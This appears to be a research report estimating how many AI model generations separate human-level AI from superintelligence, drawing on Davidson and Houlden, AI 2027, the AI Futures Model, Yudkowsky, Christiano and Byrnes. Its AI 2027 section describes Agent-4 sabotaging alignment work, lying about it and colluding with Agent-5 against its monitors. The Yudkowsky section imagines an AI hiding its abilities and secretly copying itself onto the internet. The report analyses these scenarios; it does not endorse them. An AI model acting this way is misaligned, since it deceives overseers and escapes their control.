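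Shortening training runs uses software progress that would otherwise have made the models more capable. Davidson roughly estimates that, in a case where progress accelerates, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which goes entirely into halving the length of the training run. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after one doubling of software, retraining raises that to two, so it slows the fastest explosions the most. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, no result changed by more than two percentage points.

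Retraining matters more if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In a spreadsheet model, Davidson supposed that a 100-day run had just produced the first AI capable of full automation, and that the company then split its chips equally between research and continual retraining. Progress took 16 months to become infinite, compared with five months if new algorithms took effect at once. With a first run of 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time instead of tripling it. The note concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already become shorter or improvements that don't need retraining turn out to be large.

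A developer therefore has some control over the length of its model generations. Suppose automated researchers raise effective compute by six orders of magnitude in a year, at a steady half an order a month, and the developer trains its models one after another on the same chips.

| | Four generations | Twelve generations |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each training run | three months | one month |
| Gain from one model to the next | 1.5 orders (about 30-fold) | 0.5 orders (about threefold) |
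| Age of the algorithms when a run ends | three months | one month |

Both schedules make about the same progress in the same time. The monthly runs use a third of the computation, a loss of about half an order of magnitude, but their algorithms are two months newer, a gain of a full order of magnitude. The company that trains twelve models therefore ends the year slightly ahead.

At today's pace, the same comparison favours long runs. A run of $L$ months collects computation in proportion to $L$, but the model misses every algorithm that researchers find in the meantime. If $g$ is the number of orders of magnitude that algorithms gain each month, the best length in months is

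$$L = \frac{0.43}{g}$$

That is about five months at one order of magnitude of progress a year, and 26 days at six. Faster progress therefore gives developers a reason to train more models with smaller gains between them.

There are also reasons to train fewer models. A company has to test each new model, give it post-training and move its automated researchers over to it, and those jobs may not shrink as quickly as the training run. But if the company saved up a year of improvements for one giant run, it would lose much of the feedback that made progress fast, because better software would let it run more copies of its existing AI without making any of them smarter. The developer can choose a number of generations between those extremes.

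### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra researchers can make up fairly well for a fixed supply of chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), arguing that research needs both thought and experimental data, and that more of one is a poor substitute for the other.

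The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought's model sets it at 1, so multiplying labour by 900 multiplies the effective research input by 30, and more labour can raise it without limit. Erdil and Barnett point to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. With that elasticity, if labour and chips start out equally important, 900 times the labour gives only 4.5 times the research input, and even unlimited labour would give only five times. The company would get almost the whole benefit on the first day, and smarter researchers would add very little after that. Erdil and Barnett conclude that the loop would stop before it had improved efficiency tenfold.

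Their other evidence is that, of the fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in computation for experiments and the fastest software progress, with each increasing by a factor of three to four per year. They also note that programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades without setting off an explosion in research. They call all this evidence low-quality, and they can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more for AI research.

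Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments use less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. They also argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that researchers could test ideas on small models and run fewer wasted experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation.

Efficiency gains help less if the important experiments are about as large as the leading model's training run, because developers use the gains to make that run more powerful, not to reduce the computing power it needs. But Davidson and Houlden point out that growing supplies of chips haven't let companies run more experiments of that size either, since the leading training runs have grown too. Software still improved quickly. That is a good answer to the claim that progress needs ever more large experiments, but it doesn't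 show that 900 times the labour would be much use to a company that can run only a few of them.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, software alone gives the developer at most one tenfold generation after full automation, and later generations have to wait for more chips. Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would still take about as many fixed gains in effective compute, but they would be spread over years instead of months.

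### Whether anyone can know where the limits are

Other critics accept the loop but think the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is far too narrow. The researcher Lukas Finnveden noticed that an early version of the paper gave the sum of its high-end estimates as 12 orders of magnitude instead of 14. Davidson corrected the sum but still reduced it to 10. Finnveden also doubted that 14 was so extreme, since the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

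Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. The brain still does more computation per joule than the best chips, and he roughly calculates that the physical limit for ordinary computing is only about six orders of magnitude above the brain. That gives a useful sense of scale, but a limit on energy efficiency is weak evidence about learning efficiency.

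Another critic asked why better learning algorithms should give at most a 30-fold gain, when known physics would equally allow 300-fold or 3-million-fold. Davidson agreed that this estimate was especially poorly grounded, and that the limits are much more uncertain than he had assumed in his simulation. He reran the model with an upper bound of 16 orders of magnitude above the brain instead of 10. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of 15 years' progress in four months went from almost nothing to about 10%.

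So the objection matters a great deal for how fast and how far AI could go, but less for the number of generations between human level and a fixed threshold, such as a lead of 10 SDs. Moving the limits farther away only adds generations beyond the threshold. Limits near the low end of the range, however, could cut the chain short. Davidson and Houlden assume that six of the seven improvements on the brain are each worth at least threefold. If three of them turned out to be worth nothing, the low end would fall from 6 orders of magnitude to 4.5.

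### More room if chips improve too

Software can improve only so far on a fixed stock of chips, but automated researchers could also design better chips, and robots could eventually build more of them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much room for improvement each adds. Their figure for software is about 12 orders of magnitude, starting from an AI that takes 10^29 FLOP to train and already matches the best humans. They count in "GPT-sized" jumps of three orders of magnitude, the gain they associate with a whole GPT version number.

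| What AI improves | Total room (orders) | GPT-sized jumps | Longest wait in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 4 | months, to train a new model | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 6 | many months, to make the new chips | 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 23 | 8 | years, to build new factories | 90% |
| The same, with all the sun's energy | 32 | 11 | | |

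Better chip technology adds six orders of magnitude if chips can approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Only about two of those six are possible with the current kind of chip. Producing more chips adds five orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth.

If progress has to go beyond software, model generations would probably arrive at uneven intervals. Davidson and colleagues think it fairly plausible that automated researchers would quickly improve software by about three orders of magnitude, then stall until chips catch up. At 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude, the AI would stall about 3.6 SDs beyond the best human, just inside the range where Greenblatt thinks people might barely keep control. The developer could get that far within months, in two generations of a hundredfold each, but the next generation would have to wait for the chip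 industry.

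## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: a ladder of named milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives its models names and dates, so a reader can count them. Davidson and Houlden instead forecast in orders of magnitude, without particular models. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, until December 2027, when its AI becomes much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The project's forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI of this kind, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

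In AI 2027, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and the scenario rates each model by how much it multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of ten, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI. Overall progress speeds up only about fivefold, because chips keep arriving at the usual rate.

### The models in the two endings

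In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, meaning it can do the job of the company's best programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and the company runs into other bottlenecks.

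Agent-4 arrives in September, and each copy of it is better at AI research than any human. Agent-3 has the job of checking Agent-4 but cannot follow the internal language Agent-4 reasons in. Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage that work. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

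In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 is ready in November. In AI research, it is twice as far beyond the best human as that person is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist, and it can quickly learn to outperform experts in other fields. Agents 2, 3 and 4 still monitor everything, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5.

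In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the same committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 after researchers catch it lying about its alignment work, and restarts older models such as Agent-3. It then builds four new models, Safer-1 to Safer-4. Safer-1 reasons in English so that people can read its thoughts.

| Model | Arrives | Multiplier | Who checks or builds it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
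| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, later 10 | People, with Agent-2 monitoring its output | Misaligned, but not plotting against the company |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50, later 70 | Agent-3 and other copies of Agent-4 | Works against the company |
| Agent-5 (race) | November 2027 | | Agent-4 designs it | Serves Agent-4 |
| Safer-1 (slowdown) | Autumn 2027 | 20 | People read its reasoning | Misaligned, but easy to catch |
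| Safer-2 (slowdown) | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 | People test training methods on Safer-1 | Aligned |
| Safer-3 (slowdown) | February 2028 | 200 | Safer-2 helps to develop it | Harder to read, but researchers accept the safety case |
| Safer-4 (slowdown) | April 2028 | | Safer-3 designs it | Superintelligent; researchers disagree about whether it is aligned |

The race ending has two generations after the superhuman coder, and the slowdown ending has five. But Safer-1 is much weaker than Agent-4, and Safer-2 only matches Agent-4. If a generation has to be more capable than every earlier model, the slowdown ending has three: Agent-4, Safer-3 and Safer-4.

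In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes one generation after human-level AI. Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and its successor is superintelligent. In the race ending, Agent-5 seems to pass both levels itself, so the gap would be zero generations.

The two endings differ more in who can understand the models than in their number of generations. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's safety team succeeds partly because it can read Safer-1's reasoning and partly because it gets lucky. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that the company had only a few months' lead and could not be confident that its methods had worked. His team tried to write a version with enough time to solve a harder alignment problem, but couldn't make the politics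 realistic.

### Thirty years of research in nine months

The AI Futures Project first estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next by improving software without AI's help, and then how much AI would shorten that time. Readers can roughly reconstruct the first estimate from the dates and multipliers in AI 2027. If the multiplier is 25 for a month, for example, people would have needed 25 months to make the same progress without AI.

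The AI 2027 scenario has four milestones: a superhuman coder in March, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and artificial superintelligence (ASI) in December. The last column below is this report's calculation, not the forecasters' published estimate.

| From | To | Time in the scenario | Multiplier | Time for people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 5 months | 4, then 10 | 2.7 years |
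| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 3 months | 25, 50, then 70 | 12 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | ASI | 1 month | 200 (assumed) | 17 years |

The multiplier of 200 is Safer-3's, used here as a stand-in for Agent-5's. The nine months produce about 31 years' worth of human research, more than half of it in the final month.

The same method gives the size of each step. OpenBrain makes nearly five years' worth of algorithmic progress between Agent-3 and Agent-4, and ten years' worth in two months between Agent-4 and Agent-5. At the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Google DeepMind's researchers use, those steps would be 2.3 and 4.8 orders of magnitude. The step to Agent-5 would be about as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

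These are probably upper limits, because people working without AI would not keep finding threefold gains every year. The AI Futures Project similarly notes that if ordinary research would reach hard limits after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them within weeks. It also estimates that Agent-4 is about 4,000 times less computationally efficient than the human brain. Ten more years of threefold gains would make its successor about 15 times more efficient than the brain. That is possible on Davidson and Houlden's estimates, but it is a large gain for a single generation.

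The forecasters thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Lifland told Filan that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning, since moving the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. The scenario is therefore weak evidence for a count of two. The team chose a small number of models to keep the story clear, and the forecast behind the scenario includes milestones but no models.

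### Five milestones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress from the present to superintelligence. The model has five milestones.

| Milestone | Definition | Resources allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Could replace an AI project's entire coding staff | 5% of the project's computation |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AC that is also as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a staff made up entirely of people with the best researcher's skill | 1% of the project's computation for the research decisions |
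| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Its lead over the project's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher | The same as for a SAR |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same as for a TED-AI |

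An Automated Coder only has to match the project's existing programmers working without AI. This is a lower bar than *AI 2027* set for its superhuman coder, which had to match a staff in which every programmer was as good as the best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

The first three milestones concern AI research, and the last two concern cognitive work in general. Only the step from TED-AI to ASI counts toward the generations after human level, but a SAR, which comes earlier, can already build its successor without human help.

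### How research taste drives the later stages

Once AI writes all the code, a company's progress depends on how many experiments its chips can run and how much it learns from each. The AI Futures Project uses "research taste" to mean skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. As chips become the bottleneck, faster coding helps less, but better research taste makes each experiment more useful.

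Whether progress then speeds up depends on two numbers. As effective compute doubles, AI's taste improves by a factor of $2^m$, but further progress also gets harder by a factor of $2^\beta$, because the easy ideas have gone. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take $b$ times as long as the one before, where

$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m - 1}$$

In the median case, $m$ is 0.248 and $\beta$ is 0.315, so each doubling of effective compute makes AI's research decisions 19% more valuable but makes the next doubling 24% harder to find. The improvement in research taste therefore doesn't quite offset the added difficulty, and $b$ is 1.2.

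If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling is quicker than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, and it happens in 38% of its simulations. The forecast behind *AI 2027* had $b$ at about 0.7, a pace that only 17% of the new simulations reach. Ten doublings take about three times as long as the first one when $b$ is 0.7, compared with 26 times as long when it is 1.2. The real difference would be smaller, because the new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which the old one left out.

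The change came mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The forecasters based the new estimate on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. Greenblatt used similar evidence for his rate of 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude.

The AI Futures Model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each SD therefore multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.53. If a doubling of effective compute multiplies that value by 1.19, the doubling is worth 0.41 SDs, and a tenfold gain is worth about 1.35 SDs. These figures are calculated here from the model's median settings and are not given by the forecasters. They only weakly support Greenblatt's rate, since both estimates rely on similar records.

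The assumption that taste keeps growing exponentially with SDs is a bigger leap. In a project with a thousand researchers, a SIAR must be 9.3 SDs above the median. By the rule above, each of its experiments would be worth about 50 times as much as the median researcher's, though the model caps taste, which reduces this somewhat. If good judgement about experiments can't be worth that much, progress will slow before the AI becomes a SIAR.

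### Lifland's odds

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that ASI follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own odds are higher, at 30% and 60%. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, any of which could keep progress going if software improvements stalled. He also thinks companies with vast amounts of AI labour would move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

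The model's median run takes about five years to get from AC to ASI, compared with about a year in *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts. But he trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on the date of the first milestone. He expects little evidence about takeoff to emerge in the following year, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more than better estimates of the model's settings.

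A correction in January 2026 made the new model's predicted takeoff slightly slower. By autumn 2026, AI had not reached even the first milestone, judging by how often OpenAI's agents still needed help with research tasks.

Lifland's odds limit the number of models only if companies keep releasing them at a steady pace. At OpenAI's 2026 pace of perhaps six new top models in under a year, the 30% chance of reaching ASI within a year becomes a 30% chance of reaching it in about seven releases or fewer, and the 40% chance of taking more than three years becomes a 40% chance of needing more than twenty. By this estimate, a chain of two models, as in AI 2027's race ending, requires both a fast takeoff and a company that replaces its models less often than OpenAI did in 2026.

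### Superintelligence in orders of magnitude

This report uses Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude to convert the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI into effective compute. At that rate, the 10 SDs between the best person in a field of two million and an ASI take 8.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 200 million.

From a TED-AI that only just matches the best person, that distance is nine generations of 10x each or five of 100x each. If the developer instead trains numbered flagships spaced as OpenAI's used to be, 2.25 to 3 orders of magnitude apart, it needs three or four. At the rate of 1.35 SDs from the AI Futures Model's own settings, the distance falls to 7.4 orders of magnitude, which is still at least three flagships.

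The distance changes with the number of people in the pool.

| People in the pool | Best person above the median | ASI beyond the best person | Orders of magnitude | Tenfold generations | Hundredfold generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 SDs | 6.2 SDs | 5.2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 million | 5 SDs | 10 SDs | 8.3 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 million | 5.6 SDs | 11.2 SDs | 9.3 | 10 | 5 |

The AI Futures Project's SAT convention points towards the lower rows, and once the pool is in the millions its exact size hardly matters.

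A distance of 8.3 orders of magnitude can also be used to check whether the slowdown ending is consistent. Safer-3 works for about two months at a multiplier of 200, which is equivalent to 33 years of research by people alone. To cover 8.3 orders in that time, software would have to improve by a quarter of an order a year at the human pace, or about half the recent rate. The step from Safer-3 to Safer-4 could therefore go from human level to ASI in a single generation, but only if returns to research fall by no more than about half over that distance. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate leaves 9.5 orders between the best human researcher and the limits of software, so Safer-4 would be close to those limits.

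### Where milestones and generations come apart

A milestone marks a level of ability, and a company can pass it at any point in a model's life. Agent-5 arrives in November as a superintelligent AI researcher and becomes an ASI in December, with no new model in between. In the slowdown ending, the company trains Safer-1 and Safer-2 without passing any new milestone. It also trains many misaligned models on the way to Safer-2 and reads their reasoning to see what went wrong. These models are unnamed, but a safety team would have had to check each one.

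The scenario's models also change continuously. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and never finishes training it. By June 2027 the company has chosen to keep adding reinforcement learning to its existing models instead of starting giant new training runs. Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. If OpenBrain updated its later models daily too, it would produce about 270 versions between March and December. The scenario introduces a new name when the changes are large enough to matter to the story. Someone worried about errors passing from one model to the next might need to count the daily versions as well, although each step would be tiny.

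A company can also pass some milestones without building a more capable model. An AI that needs 6% of the project's computation to replace all the programmers is not yet an Automated Coder, because the limit is 5%. Cutting the computation it needs by a fifth would make it one, even if its abilities did not improve.

A TED-AI or an ASI is allowed three months of preparation, and in *AI 2027* Agent-4 needs only two months to produce Agent-5. If preparation can include further training, a model could qualify because of what it became during those months. It would then be even harder to distinguish a model that learns a new job from one that builds its successor.

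The least certain part of the ladder is the link between the research milestones and the general ones. The model simulates skill at AI research, and the forecasters call their translation of that skill into general ability "very rough". One setting fixes how far beyond a SAR an AI must be in research to count as a TED-AI, measured in gaps between the median researcher and the best one. In a project of a thousand researchers, one such gap is 3.1 standard deviations, or 2.6 orders of magnitude at Greenblatt's rate. A SIAR is by definition two gaps beyond a SAR.

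If a TED-AI needs one gap, the developer reaches human level after one or two generations of AI that is already superhuman at research, each a hundredfold step. If it needs two gaps, human-level AI arrives together with the SIAR, after three such generations. That could mean as many hand-overs before human level as after it, all without human researchers doing the work. Nobody has data on how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would learn law or medicine. Such a researcher might need no new model if it learns as quickly as Agent-5, or several if experience in those fields is slow to collect.

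### A slower plan from the same team

In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing it for a podcast, say that in the scenario the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment and on spreading power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, who wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

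A longer schedule leaves room for smaller steps. If the 8.3 orders of magnitude were spread evenly over ten years and a company released one flagship model a year, each would have about seven times the effective compute of the last. By comparison, the step from Agent-4 to Agent-5 in the race ending could be as large as 60,000-fold. A longer schedule does not guarantee small steps, however, so an agreement meant to keep them small would have to limit the gain from one model to the next as well as the overall pace.

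## The case for a single step: Yudkowsky and Byrnes

A limit on the gain from one model to the next helps only if developers can approach superintelligence in stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expect no stages long enough to be useful. They think that once developers first get a truly general system working, more chips or a little more work will make it superintelligent. The number of generations between human-level AI and superintelligence would then be one, or so close to one that nobody could use an earlier AI to check a later one.

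### From an ordinary person to Einstein

Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that people measure intelligence on too short a scale, with a dim person at one end and Albert Einstein at the other. On a scale long enough for mice, chimpanzees and every machine that could be built, the two are almost at the same point. He imagines AI moving steadily up this longer scale. As it passes the mouse and the chimpanzee, people still think it stupid because it cannot talk fluently or write a scientific paper. Then it crosses the small gap from below the dimmest person to above Einstein, perhaps within a month, which looks like a sudden leap even though the AI is improving at the same pace as before.

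The argument has three premises:

1. Human brains all have nearly the same design, so people differ from one another far less than possible minds do.
2. AI improves at a fairly steady rate on the longer scale.
3. AI does not slow down when it reaches human level.

Biology supports the claim about brains. The claim of steady progress is harder to test because the longer scale has no agreed unit. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimisation power (roughly, the ability to steer the world towards chosen outcomes) divided by the resources used. This definition covers any kind of mind, but it doesn't establish whether steady gains in effective compute produce steady or shrinking gains in intelligence. An AI that learns from human writing may well slow down at human level, which is why Aschenbrenner thought developers would need an equivalent of self-play.

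Even if all three premises hold, they do not bring the count down to one. The AI Futures Project puts superintelligence twice as far above the best person as that person is above the median, so an AI that went from median to best in one generation would need two more at the same pace. In a large field, that remaining distance is 10 SDs. A single numbered flagship adds 2.25 to 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so it could cover the distance only if each order added 3.3 to 4.4 SDs, roughly three to four times Greenblatt's best guess. The case for one step therefore needs a reason for AI progress to speed up sharply around human level, and Yudkowsky finds one in human evolution.

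### Chimpanzees and humans

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Since then humans, but not chimpanzees, have built cities and nuclear reactors. Chimpanzees have more neurons than rhesus monkeys by a similar factor, but that increase had no comparable result.

A fourfold increase is only 0.6 orders of magnitude. The jump from one GPT flagship to the next spans four or five increases of that size, so if AI has a similar threshold, one model could be well below it and the next well above it.

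Brain size probably explains the smaller part of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a much smaller brain. In *New report*, the post announcing his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better "software", meaning how the brain is wired. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution would have kept enlarging them only if extra brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile. He therefore reads the growth in size as a sign that the wiring was improving.

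In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) written debate about the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky argued that evolution cannot have changed very much between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans, because natural selection works by adding a small number of genes. It selected those genes for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the brain they produced could also do nuclear physics. He inferred that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

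Yudkowsky's paper considers another explanation for the gap. Humans may have overtaken chimpanzees largely because they became able to accumulate knowledge, a gain that a species makes only once. Language models start with that gain because they train on human writing, so a later system would have a smaller jump left to make.

Quintin Pope develops this objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a prediction by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares that AI abilities will at some point suddenly extend far beyond their training, as human abilities did, while the AI's alignment fails to keep up. Pope replies that the move from biological evolution to culture unlocked a hidden reserve of resources, larger by a factor of about a billion, and that AI research has nothing like it. Each leading model uses many times the computation of the one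 before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11% of the newest model's computation (a tenth plus a hundredth and so on), so a developer who could reuse all of it would gain very little. Pope's argument makes a jump from accumulated experience unlikely, but a jump from a better learning algorithm would not depend on reusing old computation.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics argue that brains are already efficient and that progress in intelligence is smooth. A commenter on *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* answers that the same reasoning would show that humans could never have far surpassed other animals. Another commenter expects software gains of one to three orders of magnitude over six to twelve months before AI has to wait for new hardware. If each generation is a hundredfold gain, that would be one or two generations. This is also a small number, but for a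 different reason, which is that progress runs out.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known answer to the chimpanzee comparison in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was selecting for individuals that left more offspring, and that the ability of a large group to do science was a by-product. A quantity that nobody is optimising can change abruptly while the optimised one changes smoothly. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so long before their systems matched humans they would have something much more useful than a chimpanzee, because they would have given up speed or low cost to get it.

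Christiano also expects a weaker version of any powerful technology to come first. He reasons that if one company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could only transform the world, and collected the profits. He therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

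In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky concedes that the path should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, and he finds it plausible that AI will first become general in a form weaker than a human. But he denies that a weaker version must be nearly as useful, since a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may do far less than 95% of the job. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and the Wright brothers' earlier machines were not just slower aeroplanes.

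He makes a similar point about AI that improves itself, using the multiplication factor of a reactor, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round of fission. At a factor $k$ below 1, one neutron starts a chain with an average total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. At 0.999 that is a thousand, and then the chain dies out. At 1.001 the expected number grows without limit. A difference of 0.002 in the design separates the two outcomes.

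The comparison with a nuclear reactor is good evidence that smooth improvement can have sudden effects, but it doesn't support a gap of only one model generation. If each round of fission produces 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number of neutrons takes about 690 rounds to double, which happens quickly in a reactor because each round is so short. If a round of AI self-improvement means training a new model, an intelligence explosion of this kind would involve a very large number of models trained in quick succession.

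Yudkowsky's own illustration involves four new systems, though he warns against treating it as his only scenario. An AI produces a successor that is better at building AI. The successor rebuilds itself, the developers give it ten times the computing time, and it builds something much more general. That system realises that it should hide its abilities and secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet, which becomes superintelligent. The people in the story cannot rely on each system to oversee the next, because they barely have time to look at any of them and the last steps happen in secret.

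Christiano's argument also leaves room for a single step. A weaker AI could precede a stronger one by five years or by five days, and he has no proof that it will be years. He gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Richard Ngo critiqued Christiano's answer on evolution in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and came away only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. That small shift seems about right, because the chimpanzee comparison is a single case with at least two plausible explanations.

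### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the jump more specifically. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and offers the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that it exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes believes it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Its design has to fit into a small genome, yet people have used it to run companies and build rockets, which evolution didn't prepare them to do. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so he thinks a very different kind of machine learning remains to be discovered.

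Byrnes guesses that someone could use this algorithm to train a human-level system from scratch with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-4 used, on something like one gaming graphics chip. That is between the amounts used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3. It is also about a fiftieth of the 10^24 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden attribute to a person's first 30 years, so his guess depends on the brain doing much less computation than they think.

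Byrnes's figure is also 5.7 orders of magnitude below the 10^28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for the first AI to automate AI research. That is nearly the gain Greenblatt expects from a year of automated research, but Byrnes attributes it to a single discovery that human researchers would make before any AI had replaced them.

Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will be 0 to 30 person-years of research away. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. He contrasts his estimate with the millions of person-years he reads in *AI 2027*. He expects the research to take two years at most, and he does not rule out a single training run going from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week.

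Byrnes argues that language models became impressive by imitation. Learning from human text made them useful quickly, but he expects them to have trouble getting far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not produce any. Byrnes thinks a system that can reach human understanding unaided has already solved the hard problems, so he sees nothing that would stop it there. He compares it to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it.

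For the same reason, he thinks the steady gains of language models are a poor guide to how other kinds of AI would improve. Different learning algorithms improve at different rates as computation grows, so a curve fitted to one is little help in predicting another. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models have had a long run of small algorithmic gains because they depend on huge amounts of data and computation, and that a brain-like system would not depend on them.

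The philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula for the speed of a takeoff helps to separate Byrnes from the authors of *AI 2027*:

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. In *AI 2027*, improvement is hard and gets harder, but a vast workforce of AIs overcomes the difficulty. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy, so a small human team would be enough. Both takeoffs are fast, but *AI 2027* has a series of models that each do real work, while Byrnes's takeoff might produce only a few prototypes that nobody had used.

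There could still be many prototypes. Byrnes expects a training run to take a couple of weeks, so a team that needed the full two years could fit in about fifty consecutive runs. But he thinks the prototypes would be no help as overseers, because by the time such an AI can contribute to alignment research, it will find inventing superintelligence easier. He also doesn't think a few extra steps would change much. Even if the path went through three or five levels of ability, he would expect at least one step to give the new AI enough of an advantage to overpower everything before it.

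### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, largely by applying Christiano's argument to a new algorithm. He argued that people would first have an inefficient version of the brain-like method. They would run it on the largest clusters available and combine it with language models, using imitation to fill in what the new method couldn't yet do. He therefore expects someone with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

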